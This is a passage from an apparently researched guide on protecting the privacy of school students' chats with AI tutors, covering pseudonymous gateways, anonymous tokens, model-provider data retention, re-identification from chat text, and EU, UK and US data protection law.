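*ITAS* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) describes a tutor that applies the same separation inside one system. A graduate course in quantum computing at Old Dominion University in Virginia used the tutor for a semester. The tutor recorded 10,628 events under pseudonyms, and the AI agent that answered the instructor's questions about the class had no access to real identities. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides warn that a student's questions and admissions of confusion can be enough to identify the student. The pilot had five students, so the instructor could probably have recognised most of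 them.

If the gateway goes down, nobody can use the tutor. The table needs strong protection because anyone who steals both it and the transcripts can identify the students. Whoever runs the gateway can also read the messages that pass through it, unless the browser encrypts them for the tutor provider first.

### Anonymous access tokens

A tutor provider has to know that a student's school has paid, but it doesn't have to know which student is asking. Privacy Pass is a method for proving the first without revealing the second. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, set out the roles and several ways to divide them. The division that best suits a school has the school check who the student is, while the tutor provider both issues the tokens and accepts them:

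1. The student signs in to the school's system, which confirms that she may use the tutor.
2. Her browser makes up a random token, disguises it with a second random number and sends the disguised version to the tutor provider through the school.
3. The tutor provider signs the disguised token and returns it.
4. Her browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original token.
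5. When she opens a session, her browser hands over the token and signature. The tutor provider checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the token before.

One way to do this is with a blind signature, shown here with small numbers. Suppose the tutor provider publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the power 7 and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. The student's token is 17 and her disguise is 2. Her browser calculates 17 × 2³ = 136, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, and sends the 4. The tutor provider calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16, and sends back the 16. Her browser divides 16 by the disguise and gets 8, the same signature the tutor provider would have produced by signing 17 directly. Anyone can check the signature using the published numbers, because 8³ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when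 divided by 33.

The tutor provider handled 4 and 16 when it signed, and receives 17 and 8 when the session opens. It can't match the two pairs without knowing the disguise. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the secret number from the published ones.

Even if the school and the tutor provider compared records, the tokens themselves would not connect a session to a student, but other information could. Davidson and colleagues point out that network addresses can distinguish users whose tokens look identical, and that a dishonest issuer could track one person by signing her tokens with a key used for no one else. The protection also depends on how many people a student could be confused with. If only one student at the school opens the tutor at one in the morning, and a teacher knows who was awake, the teacher can identify the student despite the token.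 The school can also tell from a request for tutor tokens that a student is about to use the tutor, though this matters little if the school set the homework.

A token only opens the session, so one of the other methods is still needed to hold the conversation's text. If the tutor provider ends a session because a student is abusing the tutor, it can't stop her from coming back with her next token.

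### Closed tabs, shared computers and second devices

In everyday use, students will notice the differences between these designs mainly when they close a tab or change computers.

| Design | The student closes the tab | Someone else uses the computer next | She switches to another device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser tab | The conversation is gone | They can read it if the tab is still open | She starts again |
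| Expiring session code | She can return within the hour if the browser kept the code | They may be able to reopen it within the hour | She starts again |
| Encrypted bundle | She can return if the browser saved the bundle | They can't read the file, but the tutor may open it for them | She starts again |
| School gateway | She can sign in and continue if the gateway holds the text | They find nothing once she has signed out | She can sign in and continue if the gateway holds the text |
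| Anonymous tokens | Depends on how the product holds the text | They could use up her remaining tokens | She needs new tokens from the school |

Developers can make a conversation in a browser tab survive a refresh by saving it in the browser's storage, but some kinds of storage keep it after the tab closes, and Europe and the UK regulate storing data on people's devices. A "finish" button that deletes the text, the code and the bundle would solve most of the shared-computer problems if students press it.

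### Other ways to link sessions

A tutor provider can adopt any of these designs and still link sessions by accident, most obviously through the school login. When a student signs in with her school account, the sign-in service usually sends the tutor a fixed identifier, and often her email address. The school can avoid this by having her sign in to a gateway, or by setting the sign-in service to confirm only that she is a student there.

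A student's network address arrives with every request. At school, hundreds of students may share one public address, but at home the address points to a household, often for weeks at a time. If she is the only teenager in the house, it points to her. The tutor provider's server needs the address to send the reply, but the provider doesn't have to keep it in its logs.

Analytics code is a program from another company that counts visitors and records what they click. It often sets its own cookie, which can last for months, and some versions record what people type. Even if a tutor provider designs its session codes carefully, adding analytics code can give each student a long-lasting identifier.

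Error logs are easy to forget because they are usually kept in a separate system. One failed request can record the conversation, the session code and the network address together in the log. They stay there for as long as the log's own settings allow, even after the tutor's server has deleted the session.

### What the model provider keeps

Some model providers store conversations unless the developer tells them not to. OpenAI keeps responses made through its main interface for 30 days unless the developer sets the "store" option to false. Google's newer Gemini interface also stores conversations, and Google gives the period as 55 days for paying customers and one day for those on the free tier. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026) records a change in July that lets paying customers choose 7, 14, 28 or 55 days. A developer who copies the sample code without checking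 the storage option will store every student's conversation unintentionally.

Turning storage off leaves the abuse-monitoring logs in place. Removing students' text from those logs requires a separate arrangement, usually called zero data retention, and its terms differ between companies. The table draws on developer documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and on Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

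| Service | Conversation storage by default | Copies kept to check for abuse | How to get zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 30 days for responses; until deleted for Conversations | Up to 30 days | Apply to OpenAI for approval |
| Anthropic API | None for ordinary calls to most models | Up to 2 years if flagged | Ask Anthropic's sales team; its Fable and Mythos models need special authorisation |
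| Google Cloud, for most Gemini models | On for the newer interface | Up to 90 days if flagged, for customers on the standard online terms | Change several settings, and check the contract |

Anthropic's pages don't quite agree on how long it keeps conversations by default. The developer documentation says that Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content unless the model requires it, while *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. A school should ask the tutor provider which applies and have the answer written into the contract.

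Zero retention also has exceptions. Even with a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that flag sessions, and may keep a flagged session for up to two years. At a school, the flagged sessions could well include some of the most sensitive ones. If a developer uses OpenAI's Conversations feature, OpenAI keeps the text until somebody deletes it, even when the customer has zero retention switched on. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review them.

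Caches are temporary copies as well. OpenAI may keep encrypted cache data for up to 24 hours, even for customers with zero retention. Google deletes its caches within 24 hours and lets customers turn them off. These caches hold numbers calculated from the student's words, and Google's may also hold the words themselves. In *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*, Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026) note that deletion requests are harder to honour when data is scattered than when it is all in one database.

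Adding features to a tutor can create more logs. If a tutor on Google Cloud uses Google Search to check facts, Google stores the search queries for up to three days, and customers can't turn that off. Google says it doesn't associate the queries with a customer or user, but a query based on a student's message could still contain something she said.

The data retention terms for a model can also depend on who hosts it. If a tutor provider has OpenAI's approval for zero retention, that approval does not carry over to the OpenAI models on Google Cloud. Google requires a new approval and, until the provider has it, logs every prompt and reply for up to 30 days, however the "store" option is set. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, under which AWS writes no requests or replies to durable storage and shares none with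 the model provider.

Providers of the most capable models are moving towards more monitoring. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for its Mythos-class models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with the approach OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious misuse becomes visible only across several interactions. OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, automatically looks for patterns of such misuse without showing the content to the company's staff.

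To combine this system with zero retention, the customer has to provide storage for the content. A tutor provider that used it would therefore keep students' conversations on its own infrastructure so that software could look for patterns across them, which is what a tutor without memory is supposed to avoid. Few schools should need to accept this, because Anthropic's rule doesn't affect its other models, and explaining how to factorise a quadratic doesn't require the most powerful model available.

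### What students say about themselves

Suppose a maths teacher at the invented school receives a transcript with no name on it, so that she can judge how well the tutor explains things. She can tell from the exercise number that the student is in a class of 30. The session was on Tuesday evening, when 18 of the class did the exercise. The student mentions a German test the next day, which leaves 7 possible students. The student also says she missed Monday's lesson, and the register shows that 2 of the 7 were absent. She mentions that her mother is ill, which is true of only one of those two, so the teacher can identify her.

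The transcript contained no name, address or date of birth, so software that removes such details would have removed nothing. Each clue was fairly ordinary. A clue that applies to half of a group halves the number of candidates, so about five unrelated clues of this kind are enough to pick out one student from a class of 30 (2⁵ = 32), and about ten are enough for the whole school (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

Once the teacher has identified one of the student's sessions, she can find the other 113 if the student had the same code all year, but not if each session had a new code.

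The teacher recognised the student from facts she already had about the class, but software can link conversations from the text alone. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested this on more than 175,000 real conversations with AI systems. They converted each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, then matched the anonymous ones to the most similar conversations from known users. They counted a user as identified if the software correctly matched at least one of that user's conversations.

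The software identified 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers from their chats with coding assistants, compared with no more than 5% for random guessing. In general-purpose chats, it identified up to 10% of roughly 500 to 1,500 users, compared with no more than 1% for random guessing. At these settings, it also wrongly identified up to 10% of users whose earlier chats it didn't have. It did worse when the known conversations were several months older than the anonymous ones.

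Pham and colleagues also tested whether the software could group anonymous conversations by author without knowing who anyone was, which is closer to linking a student's sessions. It scored 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 is perfect, while simple baselines such as random grouping scored 0.1 to 0.3.

Rewriting the messages barely reduced the number of users the software identified, partly because a single recognisable conversation is enough to identify someone. Pham and colleagues tried putting every message into the same formal style and, separately, replacing names with placeholders while removing quirks such as emoji and catchphrases.

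No one has run this test on school students. A class working through the same exercise might be harder to tell apart than programmers who each have their own project. But an attacker could have more text to work with. The 25-turn session in the token calculation contains 3,750 tokens of the student's writing, or roughly 2,800 words, while the median general-purpose chat in the test contained 45 words from the user. An attacker at the invented school would also have only 1,000 candidates. It would be unwise to describe such transcripts as anonymous just because they have no names on them.

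### What the school loses without identity, and what a gateway can restore

A tutor that can't recognise its users can't show a teacher how individual students are progressing. It also can't keep a learner profile, unless the student's device stores it, or limit how much each student uses the service. One student could use the tutor all weekend and drive up the provider's costs, and the provider could respond only by slowing the service for everybody.

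The most serious drawback of anonymity is the risk to students' safety. If a student writes that she wants to hurt herself, an anonymous tutor can give her a helpline number and encourage her to talk to an adult she trusts, but nobody at the school can go and find her. A school that has a duty to monitor individual students cannot offer full anonymity.

A gateway can restore much of this without giving the tutor provider any names. When a safety filter flags a message, the tutor provider sends the session code to the gateway. The gateway looks up the code in its table and tells the safeguarding lead which student wrote the message. This works only while the table still contains the code, so the school has to keep each entry for at least as long as an alert might take to arrive.

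Usage limits are simpler, because the gateway can count each student's sessions. The school can also limit use with Privacy Pass by giving each student a fixed number of tokens a week.

To record progress, the tutor can send the gateway a short list of results at the end of each session, such as three correct answers out of four on factorising. The gateway adds them to a learner profile that stays at the school, and teachers view the dashboard there. When the student returns under a new code, the gateway sends the tutor the estimates it needs.

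The gateway should send as few skill estimates as possible, because a detailed profile can itself identify a student. Even if the gateway rounded all 60 estimates for the maths course to low, medium or high, probably no two students would have the same pattern, and the tutor provider could use the pattern to recognise a student. If the gateway sent only the estimates for the three skills needed that evening, there would be 27 possible patterns. If the school's 1,000 students were spread evenly across them, about 37 would share each one.

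The invented school's maths department could reasonably use a gateway that assigns a new code to every session, keep conversation text in the browser tab, and use a model provider with storage turned off and a zero-retention agreement in place. The tutor's page should have no third-party analytics code, and its error logs should exclude message text. The school could still identify the student in any session while the code remained in its table, so it would need rules on who may look a student up and for what reason.

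## Data protection rules for student chats in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union regulates personal data mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU, and has since amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The two laws still work in much the same way. Under both, a school or AI tutor provider first has to establish whether a chat is personal data, then who the controller is, and then which legal ground allows the controller to use it.

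### Whether a chat is personal data

Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person. A transcript stored under a student's name clearly identifies her. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected an argument similar to one a company might make about the transcript, that a page of algebra isn't information about the student.

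Nowak failed an accountancy exam in Ireland and asked the institute that set it for all the personal data it held about him. According to the Court of Justice, the institute sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, saying it contained no personal data. The Court decided that the script did, because a candidate's answers show what he knows and how he reasons, and because the mark affects his future. The examiner's comments were also Nowak's personal data, since they expressed an opinion of his work. The examiner didn't need to know whose script it was, because the institute knew.

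By the same reasoning, a student's attempt at factorising is her personal data, as are the tutor's comments on it and the estimate in her learner profile that she has a 40% chance of having mastered the topic. The Court excluded the exam questions, so a standard textbook exercise doesn't become personal data just because the tutor sets it.

Replacing names with codes makes it harder to decide whether data is personal. *EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. The Board replaced the names with random codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the Board could match the codes to names, as datenschutz notizen explains in *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*.

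The Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. But coded data is personal data for a recipient such as Deloitte only if that recipient could reasonably identify the people who wrote it. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court assessed the duty to tell people who will receive their data from the controller's position when it collects the data. A school that knows its students' names must therefore tell them about the tutor provider, even if the provider will see codes instead of names.

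The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation's definitions are identical to the GDPR's. British courts don't have to follow EU rulings made after 2020 but may take them into account.

At the invented school, the transcripts are personal data for the school while its gateway table links the session codes to names, and may remain so afterwards if a teacher could recognise a student from what she wrote. For the tutor provider, the answer depends on what else it has:

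- If it also receives the student's email address from the school login, the code makes no difference and the chat is personal data.
- If it can ask the school to look up a code, for example under the contract, the chat is very likely personal data.
- If it receives a new code for each session, keeps no network addresses and has no way to get the names, the code alone probably doesn't identify anyone. The student's own words still might.

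With 3,000 sessions a week, some students will type their full names, and the provider can't predict which students will. It is safer to treat all transcripts as personal data and use the codes as a security measure.

The sentence "my mum is ill" is also personal data about the student's mother, if anyone can work out who she is. Health data is special category data, which EU and UK law protect more strictly. To use it, a controller needs a further legal condition as well as a lawful basis. A maths department will have trouble finding such a condition for keeping that sentence in a learner profile.

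### Who the controller is

Contracts usually name the school as controller and the tutor provider as its processor, but the contract alone doesn't determine these roles. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *The Children's code and education technologies (edtech)* that they depend on who actually decides why and how the data is used.

| What the tutor provider does with the chats | Its likely role |
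|---|---|
| Produces replies and updates learner profiles as the school instructed | Processor |
| Uses the chats to develop its products for its own commercial benefit | Controller |
| Uses them for research that isn't part of the service the school bought | Controller |
| Uses them for marketing | Controller |
| Offers the tutor directly to students through an app store | Controller |

Product development is the use of student chats most likely to cause a school unexpected problems. If a contract allows the provider to use the chats to "improve its services", the provider may be deciding for itself what to do with them. The school then needs to know exactly what the improvement involves, because it must have a separate justification for sending the provider data for that purpose.

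Two bodies can also be joint controllers if they decide together why and how to use the data. A ministry that selects a tutor for a whole country and a school that decides to use it could both be responsible. They can divide the work, but the student can take her request to either.

### Which lawful basis fits

A controller needs one of six lawful bases for each use of personal data. Three of them matter most for an AI tutor.

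A state school will usually rely on "public task" as its legal basis for using personal data. The law gives it the job of teaching, so it may use the data it needs to teach. Data counts as necessary only if the school couldn't reasonably achieve the same result with less. A dated estimate of the student's level in each skill could pass this test if the tutor has to plan the student's revision. Full transcripts would be much harder to justify, because no known trial shows that students learn more when the tutor keeps them.

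The ICO considers it unlikely that an edtech provider can rely on the school's public task as its lawful basis when it uses data for its own projects, beyond the school's instructions.

Legitimate interests is a more flexible basis. The controller has to identify a real interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and check that the student's interests don't outweigh its own. The law gives the student's interests extra weight because she is a child. Private schools and tutor providers can use this basis, but public authorities can't use it for their official tasks, which rules it out for most of what a state school does with an AI tutor. A provider might justify keeping brief security logs this way, but would find it much harder to justify using a 15-year-old's conversations to build a commercial product.

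The UK has recently added a lawful basis called recognised legitimate interests, which covers a short list of purposes and doesn't require the balancing test. One is safeguarding people under 18, so this basis could help a private school or a tutor provider pass on a message that suggests a child is in danger.

Consent is valid only if the student can refuse without losing out and withdraw later as easily as she agreed. A student whose maths homework is set through the tutor can't do either, so consent is unsuitable there, even though it looks like the most respectful basis because it asks her. Leiu notes in *ICO spotlight on Edtech* that the regulator has emphasised how little choice children often have over the technology their schools use.

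In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor (then about €19,000) after a school tested facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 students. The school had asked for consent, but the authority rejected it because the students depended on the school and couldn't freely refuse.

Consent can still be valid for an optional feature. The invented school's English department might let a student choose whether to save a summary of her coursework, and the tutor would work normally if she said no. If the school would keep the summary whatever she answered, it shouldn't ask for her consent.

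### The age of digital consent

Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age at which a young person can consent to an online service's use of their data without a parent's approval. The default is 16, and each EU country may lower it to no less than 13. The rule applies only if the service is offered directly to a child and the provider relies on consent.

Suppose a 14-year-old finds an AI tutor online and signs up at home, and the provider relies on consent to store her chats.

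| Country | Age | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 13 | Her own consent |
| Austria | 14 | Her own consent |
| France | 15 | Joint consent from her and a parent |
| Germany | 16 | Consent given or authorised by a parent |

Students can consent on their own at 15 in France and at 16 in Germany. If a parent must be involved, the provider must make reasonable efforts to check that the person who agrees is the parent. Article 8 of the GDPR does not change contract law, so a British 14-year-old may be able to consent to the use of her data but not to a paid subscription.

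If the same girl's state school sets the tutor as homework and relies on its public task as its legal basis, these ages don't matter, and neither she nor her parents have to consent in any of the four countries. If a school sends home a consent form anyway, some parents will refuse, and the school will then have to provide an alternative or ignore their refusal.

The UK age of digital consent remains 13, but the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law in April 2026, allows ministers to set it anywhere from 13 to 16 by regulations (Privacy Laws & Business, *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act adopted*, 2026). In July, the government decided not to raise it for now. *Government confirms further online safety measures for young people* (Coogan Jobes, 2026) reports that ministers want to see how well their planned ban on social media for under-16s works first, and may then reconsider.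 Coogan Jobes works for IAB UK, an advertising trade body that had lobbied against raising the age.

### How long the controller may keep the chats

The GDPR's storage limitation principle allows a controller to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of the data requires. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so the school has to work out when it stops needing each record. That time can differ between records from the same session.

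For example, the estimate of a student's skill in factorising may be useful for months, but the school no longer needs her answers for that purpose once the software has updated the estimate. A vague plan to analyse the transcripts one day doesn't justify keeping them. The school could keep a count of how many students struggled with factorising, provided nobody could identify a student from it.

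Guidance from the European data protection authorities lists nine signs that a use of data may be risky enough to require an impact assessment. Two signs are usually enough to require one. An AI tutor for 15-year-olds that keeps learner profiles has at least three, because it handles children's data, uses new technology and scores people. The school should assume it needs an assessment and finish it before signing the contract, while it can still ask for a different design.

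### What a student can ask for

The rights over the data belong to the student, even when she is 14, though a parent may sometimes exercise them for her. According to Mondaq's summary of the ICO's May 2026 guidance, children have the same data protection rights as adults, and organisations should consider whether the child is able to use them herself.

The right of access entitles her to a copy of her data and an explanation of what the controller does with it, normally within a month. At the invented school, that would include any transcripts, her learner profile, notes saved for later sessions and logs that the school or its provider can connect to her. In the UK, under the 2025 Act, the controller only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. Since June 2026, British controllers have also had to run a complaints procedure, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement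 of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026).

She can also have mistakes corrected, within limits that the Court set in *Nowak*. A wrong answer in an exam isn't inaccurate data, because it accurately records what the candidate wrote. The data would be inaccurate if the institute had mixed up two candidates' scripts. A tutor's records could also be inaccurate if a student's brother answered questions on her account, or if the language model marked a correct answer as wrong. She could then ask the school to correct her profile.

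Her power to stop the processing, or to have the data erased, depends partly on the lawful basis:

| Lawful basis | How she can try to stop the use | Erasure | A copy she can take to another service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Withdraw it at any time | Yes, unless another basis applies | Yes |
| Public task | Object; the controller needs compelling reasons to continue | No, if the task still requires the data | No |
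| Legitimate interests | Object; the controller needs compelling reasons to continue | Yes, if her objection succeeds | No |

A student can therefore find it harder to erase a profile held by her school than one held by an app she signed up to herself. But she can still demand that the school erase anything it no longer needs or never had a lawful reason to collect, which could include most of the remarks about her family.

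### When the controller can't tell whose chat it is

Privacy-protecting designs can make these rights hard to exercise. Suppose a tutor keeps conversations in the browser tab and gives students no persistent identifier, but a failed request leaves a few messages in an error log for a week. If a student asks for a copy of her messages, the provider can't find them, because it would have had to track every student to know which were hers.

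Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that doesn't need to identify people for its own purposes doesn't have to collect or keep extra information just to answer such requests. If it can show that it can't identify the student, it doesn't have to provide access, correction or erasure unless she supplies information that allows it to find her data, which in this example could be the session code or the exact time of the error.

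The messages don't become anonymous as a result. The provider still has to protect them, delete them on time and have a lawful basis for holding them. It also can't claim to be unable to identify a student while its own records contain her email address. The invented school couldn't use Article 11 for sessions whose codes are still in its gateway table, because it could look up the student there.

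A provider could show the session code on the screen and let the student save it. She could then use the code to request her chat later, without the provider having to recognise her at every visit.

### Storing data on the student's device

A separate European rule, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, covers anything a service stores on a person's device or reads from it. It is best known for cookies, but it also applies to text in the browser's storage and to an encrypted bundle, even if the stored item contains no personal data. The British equivalent is in the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations.

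The service needs the user's consent unless the storage is purely for sending a message over a network or is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. "Strictly necessary" means that the provider couldn't deliver the requested service without the storage, not just that the storage is useful to the provider. Performing a public task doesn't remove the need for consent, because the rule has no exemption for schools as such.

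For the designs in the previous section, the exemption would probably work out like this:

- A session code that keeps Monday evening's conversation together is strictly necessary, because the student asked for a conversation. If it stays on her device for a year, the extra time needs another justification.
- Saving the text in the browser so that it survives a refresh is probably covered while the session lasts.
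- An encrypted bundle is covered if she asks to continue her essay later. If the product saves one after every session without being asked, the case is weaker.
- A code that recognises her at every visit so that the provider can study how she uses the product isn't covered.

Since February 2026, a service in the UK can store data on a user's device without consent to compile visitor statistics for improving that service, as long as it explains this clearly and gives users a simple way to object. EU law still requires consent in most such cases. The UK exemption doesn't cover advertising or tracking students across other websites. The maximum fine the ICO can impose for breaking the device-storage rules has also risen, to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover.

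### The Austrian decision on Microsoft 365 Education

A case in Austria tested many of these rules together. A school gave a student an account with Microsoft 365 Education, a package that includes Word and Teams. Her father asked for a copy of her data in 2023 and didn't get a complete answer. In June 2024 she complained to Austria's data protection authority, with the privacy organisation noyb representing her. The complaint named her school, the regional education board, the education ministry and Microsoft Corporation.

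Austria's data protection authority found in October 2025 that the school and the ministry were joint controllers (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The ministry had negotiated the framework contract and offered the software to schools, and the school had chosen to use it. The regional board had played no part, so the authority dismissed the complaint against it.

Microsoft argued that its Irish subsidiary was a processor and that the American parent company only worked under the subsidiary. The authority accepted that Microsoft could be a processor when it merely supplied the software. But Microsoft also used data for its own purposes, including "business modelling", fraud prevention and improving energy efficiency, which made it a controller for that use. The authority held the American company responsible because it developed the product and set the policies.

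At the hearing, the ministry couldn't explain what business modelling meant or which cookies the software set. The authority had the impression that Microsoft had not fully disclosed this when it negotiated the contract. A controller can't refuse a student's request on the grounds that another company has the data, so the authority gave the school and the ministry ten weeks to get the information and give it to the student. They had to include her files and messages, connection logs, network addresses and the values of the cookies.

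A separate order gave Microsoft four weeks to explain its own uses of her data. General phrases were not enough, especially in an explanation to a child. Microsoft also had to state whether it had sent her data to other companies, because logs from her account contained the names of LinkedIn, OpenAI and the advertising company Xandr. The logs alone didn't establish what, if anything, those companies had received.

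The authority objected that Microsoft had set technically unnecessary cookies without the student's consent. Microsoft said that it used only pseudonymised data to produce statistics. The authority answered that the data had to reach Microsoft before anyone could remove the identifying details, and that this transfer was already a use of personal data. It ordered the school, the ministry and Microsoft to check for any remaining data from unnecessary cookies and delete it. It did not find it unlawful for a school to use the software purely for school purposes.

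The authority decided a second complaint in January 2026 and told Microsoft to stop using such cookies without consent. heise online's *Not allowed* quotes Microsoft's reply that schools can continue to use the product in compliance with the GDPR. Microsoft had already appealed the October decision, according to noyb's *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*, so a court could still change the outcome.

A school buying an AI tutor could end up in the same position as the Austrian school, although that case wasn't about an AI tutor and another country's authority might decide differently. Before signing, the school should ask the provider to list every cookie and every purpose for which the provider itself uses the data, in words that staff could explain to a 14-year-old. The contract should also require the provider to help answer a student's request within the legal deadline.

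### Extra British rules for children's services

The UK also has the Children's code, or Age Appropriate Design Code, which sets 15 standards for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. The standards cover areas including default privacy settings, profiling and clear explanations. The code applies to an AI tutor that students can sign up to directly, even if a charity runs it.

The code doesn't apply to schools. It also doesn't apply to a tutor supplied through a school if students can't sign up directly and the provider acts only on the school's instructions, for the school's educational purposes. But it does apply if the provider starts using the chats for its own purposes, such as developing products. A provider covered by the code must carry out its own impact assessment, as the law firm Bates Wells points out.

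The 2025 Act has since put some of the same ideas into the UK GDPR itself. Controllers that provide online services likely to be used by children must take account of three "higher protection matters" when they design how they use data:

- how best to protect and support children who use the service;
- that children may know less about the risks of data use and about their rights;
- that children have different needs at different ages and stages of development.

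This duty took effect in February 2026. According to Mondaq, the ICO considers that a provider already following the Children's code is likely to meet it. A school isn't normally an online service provider in this sense, so the duty doesn't bind it directly, but the ICO recommends that anyone who regularly handles children's data consider the same matters. For a tutor, the third matter is a reason not to give students aged 14 to 16 a privacy notice written for adults or for eight-year-olds.

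Two more codes are on the way. One will cover AI and automated decision-making. Regulations that came into force in May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to write it, and it must include guidance on children's data, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). The regulations place no new duties on companies. But once the code is final, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026).

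The code on educational technology is further from completion, because the government first has to pass regulations requiring it. The ICO announced in June that it was preparing the code, after audits of 28 companies found weaknesses in their contracts and privacy information, according to MLex's *UK EdTech providers fall short on protecting children's data, regulator finds* (2026). The code should eventually give tutor providers more specific guidance on when they are controllers.

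Until then, schools in England have guidance from the Department for Education. *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) and data protection in schools* tells them to make sure a tool protects any pupil data they enter and doesn't use it for further training. They must also check the tool's age limits. Their privacy notices must cover data the tool collects in the background, such as network addresses and browser details. The department added a section on buying educational technology to its wider guidance, *Data protection in schools*, in July 2026 and a checklist on the 2025 Act in October.

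A planned British rule could conflict with a tutor that doesn't track students. In *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that chatbots will have to introduce regular breaks for users under 18. Ministers haven't decided how often breaks will be required or exactly which chatbots the rule will cover. A tutor can time a single session without knowing who the student is, but if the rule counted a student's total use over a day, the tutor or the school's gateway would have to link her sessions.

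### Changes under way in the EU

The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what a tutor does. The Act classes some uses of AI in education as high-risk, including systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results are used only to steer a student's learning. A tutor that schools use to estimate students' skills and choose their next exercises is probably high-risk, while one that only explains a topic the student has picked probably isn't. Adding a learner profile could therefore change a product's legal status as well as its privacy risks.

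Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, document how the system works, allow for human oversight and build in automatic event logs. Those logs don't have to contain everything a student typed, but a developer could easily design them to. A provider that wants to store as little as possible should decide early which events it has to record.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for education were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A school in the EU should ask its provider which date it is working to and check that date against the current text of the Act.

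The EU AI Act already bans systems that infer people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice. On that reading, it would not cover a tutor that detects frustration in typed messages, but it would cover one that detects it in a student's voice.

Another part of the Digital Omnibus would change the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the Commission's proposal, information would count as personal data for a company only if the company itself could realistically identify the person. This resembles the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, but the EU's data protection authorities objected in February 2026 that the wording went further than the Court had and would narrow people's protection. The package would also let services measure their own audiences without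 consent, which would bring EU law closer to the new British exemption.

The law firm Stevens & Bolton still described the new definition as a proposal in 2026. If it became law, a tutor provider that received only session codes would have a stronger argument that the GDPR didn't apply to its copy of the chats. The school would still be responsible for its own copy and for the table of names, and would have to rely more on its contract to control what the provider did with 114,000 conversations a year.

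## Privacy rules for student chats in the United States and other countries

The United States has separate federal laws for particular kinds of data, along with state laws, rather than a general data protection law like the GDPR. The federal law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13, so it does not protect students aged 14 to 16.

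That gap has recently widened. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces COPPA, amended the COPPA rules in 2025, and companies have had to comply since 22 April 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). Companies now need a written retention policy for data from children under 13 and may not keep that data indefinitely. COPPA therefore requires a tutor provider to delete a 12-year-old's chats eventually, but it doesn't limit how long the provider can keep a 15-year-old's.

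### When a chat becomes an education record

If the older sister uses the tutor through her school, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, another federal law, may apply. It covers schools that receive money from the US Department of Education, which means public schools but not many private ones. It lets parents see their child's education records and, with some exceptions, stops the school from disclosing them without a parent's written consent. Cole (2021) explains in *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* that something counts as an education record only if it is directly related to a student and maintained by the school or someone acting for it.

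A chat stored under a student's name or account number is directly related to her, but this is less certain for a transcript without a name. Under FERPA's regulations, the test is whether a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of the circumstances, could identify the student with reasonable certainty. The maths teacher in the earlier example identified a student partly because she knew whose mother was ill. A school could argue that FERPA doesn't protect the transcript because someone without that knowledge would not have identified the student. European law would probably treat the same transcript as personal data.

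The same wording may not cover device codes and advertising identifiers, according to *Statement of Cody Venzke* (2025), testimony to Congress by a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. An ordinary person at the school couldn't identify anyone from such a code, but an advertising company could.

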